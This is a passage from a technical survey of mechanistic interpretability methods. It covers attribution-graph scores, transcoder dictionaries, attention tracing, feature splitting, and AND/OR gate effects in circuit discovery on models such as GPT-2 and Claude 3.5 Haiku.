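The replacement scores are far apart even though the completeness scores are almost equal, and path length probably explains most of this. If every node takes a share *c* of its input from features or the prompt, the completeness score is *c*, and the replacement score for paths of *n* edges is *c<sup>n</sup>*. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. These lengths give 0.80<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 0.60 and 0.78<sup>3.7</sup> ≈ 0.40, close to the reported scores. This is only a rough check because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

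Cross-layer transcoders also had better average scores over a larger set of prompts, and switching to them improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Larger dictionaries also improved the scores, with diminishing returns. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with about the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic.

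### The cost of pruning

To score a pruned graph, researchers count the deleted nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report results for four thresholds on a single prompt that asks the model to complete another acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The score rises by 0.12 when the graph grows from 27 nodes to 55, but by only 0.04 when it grows from 137 to 236. Readers who want a more complete graph therefore have to inspect many more features for each small gain. At the default setting, 70% of the weighted input comes from features or prompt tokens still in the graph, and the rest from error nodes and deleted features.

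A pruned graph's score can depend on how deleted nodes are counted. Lindsey and colleagues add a deleted feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If two such features contribute +0.5 and −0.4 to a later node, they add only 0.1 to the error's contribution, whereas counting them separately would add 0.9. A pruned graph can therefore score well while omitting two features whose large contributions mostly cancel.

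### Coverage of the replacement model, not the network

Both scores measure how influence is divided within the local replacement model. That model matches the original on the chosen prompt no matter how poor the dictionary is, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. A dictionary with no reconstruction error would need no error nodes, so both scores would be 1 before pruning. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a dictionary that perfectly matched the original MLPs' outputs on the training data might not compute them the same way.

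Simplifying the graph can raise the replacement score whether or not the simpler graph is accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another across layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the path into features in layer 1, and the mutual reinforcement disappears. Fewer steps give errors fewer places to enter, which favours a higher score. But if the original model relies on this reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents the model.

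Matching the original model's output more closely doesn't necessarily raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The replacement score also doesn't measure how much of the behaviour would remain if the error nodes were removed. Suppose the feature in the small example has a preactivation of 1, with 0.6 from the prompt and 0.4 from the error node. If its threshold is 0.5, removing both error nodes lowers its activation to 0.6, and the output keeps 0.42 of its original input, so the faithfulness would be 0.42. If its threshold is 0.7, the feature switches off and the output keeps nothing, so the faithfulness would be 0. The replacement score is 0.42 in both cases.

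The graph holds attention fixed, so it leaves out a feature's effect on where the model attends, and this omission cannot lower either score. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses to check by perturbing features in the original model. They use the scores mainly to compare dictionaries and to find prompts on which the method works badly.

### What the published diagrams leave out

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. For publication, researchers usually choose the nodes that seem most informative and combine similar ones into groups called supernodes. In the "DAG" diagram, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts form one supernode, because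 only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

This last selection depends on both influence and what the researchers find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues say their diagrams often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure whether the remaining nodes were sufficient, so the scores for the full or pruned graph do not apply to the diagrams.

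Neuronpedia's tools can score a hand-picked subgraph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores that count only influence passing through the features a researcher has grouped as explained. If the researcher leaves the "maths problem" features out of every group, the influence of those features counts as unexplained.

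## Reconstruction errors, attention and inactive features missing from feature graphs

An attribution graph is incomplete even before pruning. Its error nodes stand for computation that the dictionary did not learn. The graph takes the model's attention as given and contains only features that were active on the prompt. The dictionary may also compute the right activations through steps that the network does not take. Error nodes appear in the graph and lower its scores, but the other problems can leave the scores unchanged.

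### Error nodes as dead ends

Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, that asked for malware in the form of an Office macro that would search for passwords. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where its reply began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

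Ameisen and colleagues think the dictionary did badly here because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. This is a weakness for safety work, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways. More ordinary prompts can have the same problem. In their joint study of attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

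### Running a circuit without its errors

Sparse feature circuits allow a more direct test of how much the errors matter. The agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found need the residual-stream errors, but ablating only a few of the circuits' nodes eliminated the behaviour even when every SAE error stayed in place, so the errors could not do the task alone. Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

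A follow-up on Gemma-2-2B examined where the errors act, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit again destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The most important error node, in layer 17, fed directly into a layer-18 feature for plural subjects. On this task, the errors seem to matter largely because they help activate features already in the dictionary, so a circuit that kept those features but dropped the errors would lack part of what activates them.

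It is less clear what the errors contain. They may include features that the network builds up over several layers, which an SAE trained on a single layer could miss when they are only partly built. They may also include logical combinations of simpler features. The same researchers trained linear probes on the errors to look for such combinations, but the results were inconclusive.

### Better dictionaries

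Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, and so can changes to how a dictionary allocates its features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the number in each layer vary. With 360 active features per token, its graphs scored slightly better than those of a dictionary with a fixed number in each layer. Averaged over 100 prompts, their replacement scores were 0.04 higher and their completeness scores were 0.008 higher.

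Reconstruction error does not reliably predict how well a graph will score. In the same comparison, a JumpReLU dictionary had the worst reconstruction of the four designs but the second-best replacement score. It used 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths through features. Lindsey and colleagues tested skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. In GPT-2, these had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders but generally no better replacement scores, possibly because the connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

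Using neurons as features avoids reconstruction error only if the researcher keeps all of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps the top *k* neurons and tests learned corrections that make up for some of what the dropped neurons contributed.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote saying "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word. The likely reason is induction, since the current word is "Aunt" and "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could find this explanation, so their graph might be considered a step backwards.

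The cause is the fixed attention weights. The graph shows what information the heads moved, but not the comparison of queries and keys that determined where they attended. This may also be why "National" had so little influence in the graph for the "DAG" acronym, since Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

In other cases, the graph leaves out the central step of the computation. For example, the model was asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of features on the tokens after the letter B in the question, but the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

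### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position *q* to position *k* is

$$s = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where *x<sub>q</sub>* and *x<sub>k</sub>* are the residual stream at the two positions and *W<sub>QK</sub>* combines the head's query and key weights. Kamath and colleagues write each activation as a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error, then multiply out:

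$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j \;+\; \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

As before, *f<sub>i</sub>* is a feature's activation and *v<sub>i</sub>* is its direction. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one at each position. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them and inspect the largest.

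They also need to know which heads carry a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge may pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can go through one of the heads or bypass attention at each layer. That gives 13<sup>5</sup>, or about 370,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The part of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* that attention carries is then

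$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\,v_s\right)\alpha_h$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the two activations, *V<sub>h</sub>* and *O<sub>h</sub>* are the weights head *h* uses to transform the information it moves, and *α<sub>h</sub>* is the head's attention weight between the two positions. Each term measures how much one head contributes to the edge.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names interact with features for titles that precede names. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted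 generic names for aunts.

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to an option because "correct answer" features were active on it. In the graph, these features appear to depend on features for 1945 as the year the war ended and for the question's mention of the war's end. The researchers could not trace the mechanism further because error nodes, which represent what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, hid the inputs from other tokens.

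A model's answer sometimes depends on which attention heads carry a signal, which a graph that adds all heads together cannot show. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, similar features on "banana" feed into the features for whether the statement is true, and the small differences between the two cases don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

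Explaining a score still does not fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of other positions. If only two positions are available and their scores are 5 and 3, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.88. Raising the second score to 5 cuts that weight to 0.5, even though the first score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position but have no automatic way to identify the important competing positions. Their graphs also lose the linear effects through MLPs that transcoders provide, so edges through the MLPs may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt in question.

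The ACC++ method explains attention without a dictionary. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, it uses a single forward pass, without patching, to identify the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

### Replacing the attention layers

Researchers can also train a sparse replacement for attention, just as they train transcoders to replace MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that this is necessary because of attention superposition, in which one head performs several functions and one function is spread over several heads. If so, studying each original head separately could be misleading.

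Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads and writes along a single direction. Only the most active heads contribute at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to a function that the original model spreads over several heads.

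For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored as more interpretable than SAE features in 6 of 24 automated comparisons, less interpretable in 3, and not significantly different in the other 15.

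OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia can now generate feature graphs using these models for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa node, the graph lists the features and pairs of features that most influence where the node attends.

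The name refers to the types of layer covered. Lorsa is trained to approximate each attention layer's output, so it can introduce reconstruction errors where the usual graphs use the real attention layer. Anthropic had this problem with related methods. One of these, the multitoken transcoder described in its Transformer Circuits Thread, has features that move between positions using combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues found that errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph, so they chose SAEs on the residual stream.

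*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) simplifies the model itself by training GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer positions. It then compares ten pruned attribution graphs of this sparse model with those of ordinary GPT-2. To account for 90% of the attention behind the graphs' edges, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. The sparse model's graphs explain only the retrained model, whose mechanisms may differ from the original's. The transcoders for both versions had replacement scores above 80%, so the score did not reflect how much harder attention was to explain in the ordinary model.

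### Features that matter because they are off

A feature can affect an answer by staying inactive. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) found that features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, or makes up an answer when it should decline, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off.

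The usual graph cannot show when some features affect the answer by keeping another feature inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +1.5 from the question and −2.0 from features for a known name. Its preactivation is −0.5, which is below its threshold, so its activation is 0. Every edge leaving it therefore has a weight of 0, and the feature does not appear in the graph. Yet if we ablated the known-name features, its preactivation would rise to 1.5 and it could change the answer.

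So far, researchers have addressed this by comparing paired prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used questions about Michael Jordan and about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and kept the features that were active on at least one prompt. This let them add the "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph and trace what suppressed them. The method requires a good guess about which contrast matters, though part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without such a guess. It also misses features that are inactive on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching automatically for features that would become active if a single other feature were ablated, but there are tens of millions of inactive features, so the search could be large.

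Studying the dictionary's weights across all prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. Many of these weights play no real role, and an appealing way to filter them is to keep only the connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are almost never active together, so the filter removes their connection. TWERA, the measure that Goel and colleagues used to tell the two "green" features apart, also depends on joint activity, so it could miss suppression too.

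### Steps that the dictionary skips

If a dictionary reproduces a network's activations through steps that differ from the network's own, its graphs will omit steps the network takes and may include steps it doesn't take. The chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that disappeared from the cross-layer graph may be an example.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy network whose mechanism is known. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.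 The graph therefore showed one step where the network takes two. In the network itself, ablating the second-layer neuron makes the answer unavailable.

The paper argues that the training loss rewards such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty on a cross-layer feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. If the feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap. With activations and constants set to 1, the penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 for the four together. Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty, even if the network computes those outputs from intermediate results.

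Tests on real models fit this account. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" when reciting a standard software licence. The per-layer graph contained a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing it changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no such feature in the cross-layer graph, which made the answer look like pure memorisation.

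Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Readers of an early version asked whether a shortcut matters if it gives the right output on every input. One cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and proposed testing the toy dictionary on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. The difference matters for knowing whether a model worked out an answer or looked it up.

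Their preferred repair, which they had not tested, is to penalise a feature's output to each layer separately, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalised as much as four features. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. One reason to keep the long-range features is that, in a per-layer graph, one missing feature in a chain can stop researchers from tracing any further back. A cross-layer feature that spans the chain avoids this problem.

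Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a function that returns the absolute value of each input separately. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a feature for that point,

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

although the original function does not treat the point specially. The feature is attractive because it handles *p* with one active feature instead of three.

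The mistake shows when the input changes slightly. With *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) at *p*. If the first input rises to 1.1, the true output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which list how sensitive each output is to each input. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. He presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition creates sensitivities that an explanation should leave out.

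Olah also argues that there is a limit to how far a transcoder can diverge, because it has to match the network's activations after every layer. The toy results for cross-layer transcoders suggest that this limit is weaker when one feature can write to many layers.

Researchers check for altered mechanisms by perturbing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of this error may come from freezing the normalisation rather than from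 the dictionary. The graphs are therefore better evidence about effects across a few layers than across many.

### General features that go missing on particular prompts

A concept that the model uses can be absent from a graph because the dictionary has split it across several features, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each relevant feature was active on only some of them. Features also tended to be less general in larger dictionaries. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore fail on another, even if the model does the same thing both times.

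In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for New York and another that responds to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. Training for sparsity encourages this, because if the New York feature also carries the information "US city", a second feature doesn't need to be active. On a prompt about New York, the general feature is inactive, so it is missing from the graph. Someone who knows from other prompts that the model uses a "US city" feature might wrongly conclude that it does not use that concept here.

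Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on the greater-than task in GPT-2. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. An earlier analysis of the task described the computation somewhat differently, and an important reason for the difference was that the transcoder features were so narrow. Attribution graphs for addition also contain narrow features. Evidence suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but the graphs show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this as the transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure, and suggest merging graphs from many prompts to recover the general algorithm.

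Researchers currently deal with feature splitting by grouping related features into supernodes by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. A smaller dictionary reduces splitting because its features are more general, but it captures less of the computation and so leaves larger errors. Matryoshka SAEs are one proposed way around this trade-off, since they may allow broad and narrow features to coexist.

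## Redundant and cooperating components that selection misses

A circuit can omit a component that was active on the prompt and included in the search. Most methods measure a component's effect by changing it while the rest of the model stays the same, so they can miss a component whose effect depends on another component. Chen and colleagues explain these omissions with three kinds of logic gate.

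### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A gate consists of several sender nodes that feed one receiver node. Each sender is either on (1) or ablated (0). In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all the senders are on. In an OR gate, one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the senders' separate contributions add up.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network in which four inputs feed two gates, and a third gate adds the results:

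$$B_1 = A_1 \wedge A_2 \qquad B_2 = A_3 \vee A_4 \qquad C = B_1 + B_2$$

We can write the AND gate as ReLU(*A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub> − 1) and the OR gate as min(1, *A*<sub>3</sub> + *A*<sub>4</sub>). Suppose all four inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Then *C* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

Noising starts with every input on. Turning off *A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub> switches off the AND gate, so noising finds both. Turning off *A*<sub>3</sub> leaves *A*<sub>4</sub> on, so the OR gate still outputs 1 and *A*<sub>3</sub> seems irrelevant. The same happens with *A*<sub>4</sub>.

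Denoising starts with every input off. Restoring either *A*<sub>3</sub> or *A*<sub>4</sub> switches on the OR gate, so denoising finds both. Restoring only *A*<sub>1</sub> or only *A*<sub>2</sub> does nothing because the AND gate needs both, so denoising finds neither.

| Gate | Effect of noising one sender | Effect of denoising one sender | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
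| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the earlier OR gate example, min(1, *a* + *b*), each input scores 0 from a clean gradient or from integrating along that input alone. Integrating while both inputs move together gives each a score of 0.5. The AND gate's inputs also score 0.5 each when they move together, because the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Integrating along this joint path therefore finds all four inputs but does not distinguish the two gates.

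Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimation with noising finds no OR edges at all. They tested EAP, which uses only the gradient on the clean prompt, so their conclusion may not apply to EAP-IG, which integrates gradients along a path between the clean and corrupted inputs. Greedy searches and learned masks usually find one edge of an OR gate.

### The smallest circuit that passes each test

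To be fully faithful, a circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. To get a removal score of 0, it needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. We can see why in the toy network if we treat only its four inputs as removable.

| Inputs in the circuit | *C* with only the circuit on | Faithfulness | *C* with the circuit removed | Removal score |
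|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>3</sub> | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>3</sub>, *A*<sub>4</sub> | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Searches usually rely on noising and favour small circuits, so they tend to find the circuit in the top row. Replacing *A*<sub>3</sub> with *A*<sub>4</sub> would give an equally good circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that intervention but does not establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

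Chen and colleagues' proofs assume that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output, so the removal test is weaker in a deeper network. If the circuit in the top row also included the edge from *B*<sub>2</sub> to *C*, removing the circuit would cut off *A*<sub>4</sub> as well, and the removal score would be 0 even though *A*<sub>4</sub> is missing from the circuit.

### Combining noising and denoising

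Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions at once. If *x* is the clean prompt and *x̃* the corrupted one, they choose the circuit *C* from the full graph *G* that minimises

$$D\big(p_G(x)\,\|\,p_C(x,\tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_G(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_C(\tilde{x},x)\big)$$

subject to a limit on size. *D* measures the distance between two sets of predictions. In the noising term on the left, the circuit's edges carry clean activations and all other edges carry corrupted ones, and the model should still give the clean answer. The denoising term reverses the two, so the circuit is corrupted, everything else is clean, and the model should still give the corrupted answer. A circuit that left out *A*<sub>4</sub> would do badly on the denoising term, because *A*<sub>4</sub> alone would switch the OR gate back on.

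Each search method needs a slightly different change:

- ACDC adds the increases in KL divergence from the two directions and compares the sum with its threshold.
- EAP adds the scores from the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. This gives the same ranking as averaging the two gradients, which Hanna and colleagues had already tested as a cheap alternative to EAP-IG.
- Edge Pruning learns a separate mask for each direction and averages them, since training on both objectives together can make their gradients interfere.

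In the toy network, the combined gradient score is 1 for each AND or OR input and 2 for each ADDER input. The method can therefore find all three kinds of input, but under a tight size limit it would keep the ADDER edges first. PIE's reranking for joint effects, by contrast, favors AND gates over OR gates, because it counts the positive synergy of an AND gate but treats the negative synergy of an OR gate as zero.

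Comparing the circuits from the two directions also sorts the edges by gate type. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, those that only denoising finds are OR edges, and those that both find are ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues checked this on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one, and for OR gates, removing one did little. The OR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because noising had already excluded those edges for having little effect.

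### The problem of matching circuit sizes

This sorting depends on how large the two circuits are. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and the method will label them AND edges. A much larger denoising circuit produces false OR edges in the same way.

Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Their misclassification measures were acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size, so they used roughly equal sizes throughout.

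However, equal sizes are not always right. Suppose a model uses 60 ADDER edges, 40 AND edges and 10 OR edges for a task. Ideally, noising would find 100 edges and denoising would find 70. If we require 100 from each, denoising has to add 30 more, and any that noising did not select are counted as OR edges. With equal sizes, the method always reports as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model contains. Its estimates of how common each gate is are therefore less reliable than its evidence that edges are missing.

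### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and an agreement task in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves" rather than "herself". They compared circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges.

For circuits of equal size, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing those found by noising alone, as measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. The gap was largest for EAP, which fits the prediction that its usual scores miss every OR edge. Some improvement was likely because the denoising term is close to the removal test, which also corrupts the circuit while keeping everything else clean.

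Faithfulness was about the same as with noising alone for ACDC and Edge Pruning. It was clearly better for EAP, probably because the usual version of EAP misses even the one OR edge that faithfulness requires. Denoising alone produced less faithful circuits for all three methods.

The combined method also gave more consistent circuits across repeated runs. For each setting, Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. The table shows how much the combined method reduced this count on average on IOI.

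| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Two circuits of 5,000 edges each can differ by up to 10,000 edges, so even the largest reduction is only about 5% of the maximum possible difference. This supports the claim that arbitrary choices within OR gates cause some of the variation, but not that they cause most of it.

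The gates recovered with ACDC on IOI largely fit what researchers already knew about the circuit. AND gates usually join heads with different functions. For example, induction heads need input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The ADDER gates had the largest effects on the output.

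Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mainly theoretical. The combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, so it is difficult to show directly that they are better. The researchers suggest that the gates could help control models. If one task needs an edge that another requires removing, knowing that the edge belongs to an OR gate in the first task would resolve the conflict. Later papers that adopted the framework include *CLUE* (2025), on unlearning in language models, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on changes to models after their initial training.

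### Interactions that are only partly AND or OR

Real components rarely behave exactly like logic gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a continuous version of the same idea. They show that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

where the interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is the last column of the table of gates, so it is positive for AND, negative for OR and zero for ADDER, but in a real model it can take any value.

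In GPT-2 small, the interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Negative interactions kept the noising effects of backup name movers small. Ranking by denoising instead missed duplicate token and previous token heads, which scored close to zero because their importance depends on other heads being active at the same time.

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. It tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations, and it is zero if the later layers add the effects of the component and everything that bypasses it. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings of heads by noising and denoising correlated at 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.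 Searching in both directions should therefore add little when the prompts are nearly identical and much more otherwise.

Tests on artificial networks may understate the problem. Researchers evaluate discovery methods on transformers compiled from known programs, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of the 129 they examined. A method could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still miss redundant components in a trained model.

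Groups of components also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit did. Even accurate scores for individual heads cannot predict this.

### Preempted causes

Philosophers found a similar problem in counterfactual theories of causation, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited the weaknesses of these theories.

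Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the simple theory implies that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, and it corresponds to an OR gate. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and breaks the bottle, Billy's rock is a preempted cause. It didn't break the bottle, but it would have if Suzy had missed.

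Mueller treats the backup name movers as a case of preemption. This distinction limits what the combined method can find, because a preempted component may be inactive on both prompts. Let *u* be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, with a primary component *p*, a backup *b* and an output *y*:

$$p = u \qquad b = 0.7\,\text{ReLU}(u - p) \qquad y = p + b$$

In an ordinary run on either prompt, *b* is 0. Noising or denoising it replaces 0 with 0, so neither changes the output. Its attribution score is also 0, even when we integrate along the input. But if we noise *p* on the clean prompt, *b* rises to 0.7 and the output falls by only 0.3. A search that uses both noising and denoising would find *p* and miss *b*.

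Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a score based only on a component's behaviour in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The real backup heads are partly active in the intact model, where together they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference, compared with 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Ordinary scores therefore contain some information about them.

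Mueller recommended intervening in both directions and testing sets of components together. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in large language models, where components with similar functions usually each add something to the output. Chen and colleagues' OR gates are evidence that something close to overdetermination occurs in GPT-2 small.

### Self-repair

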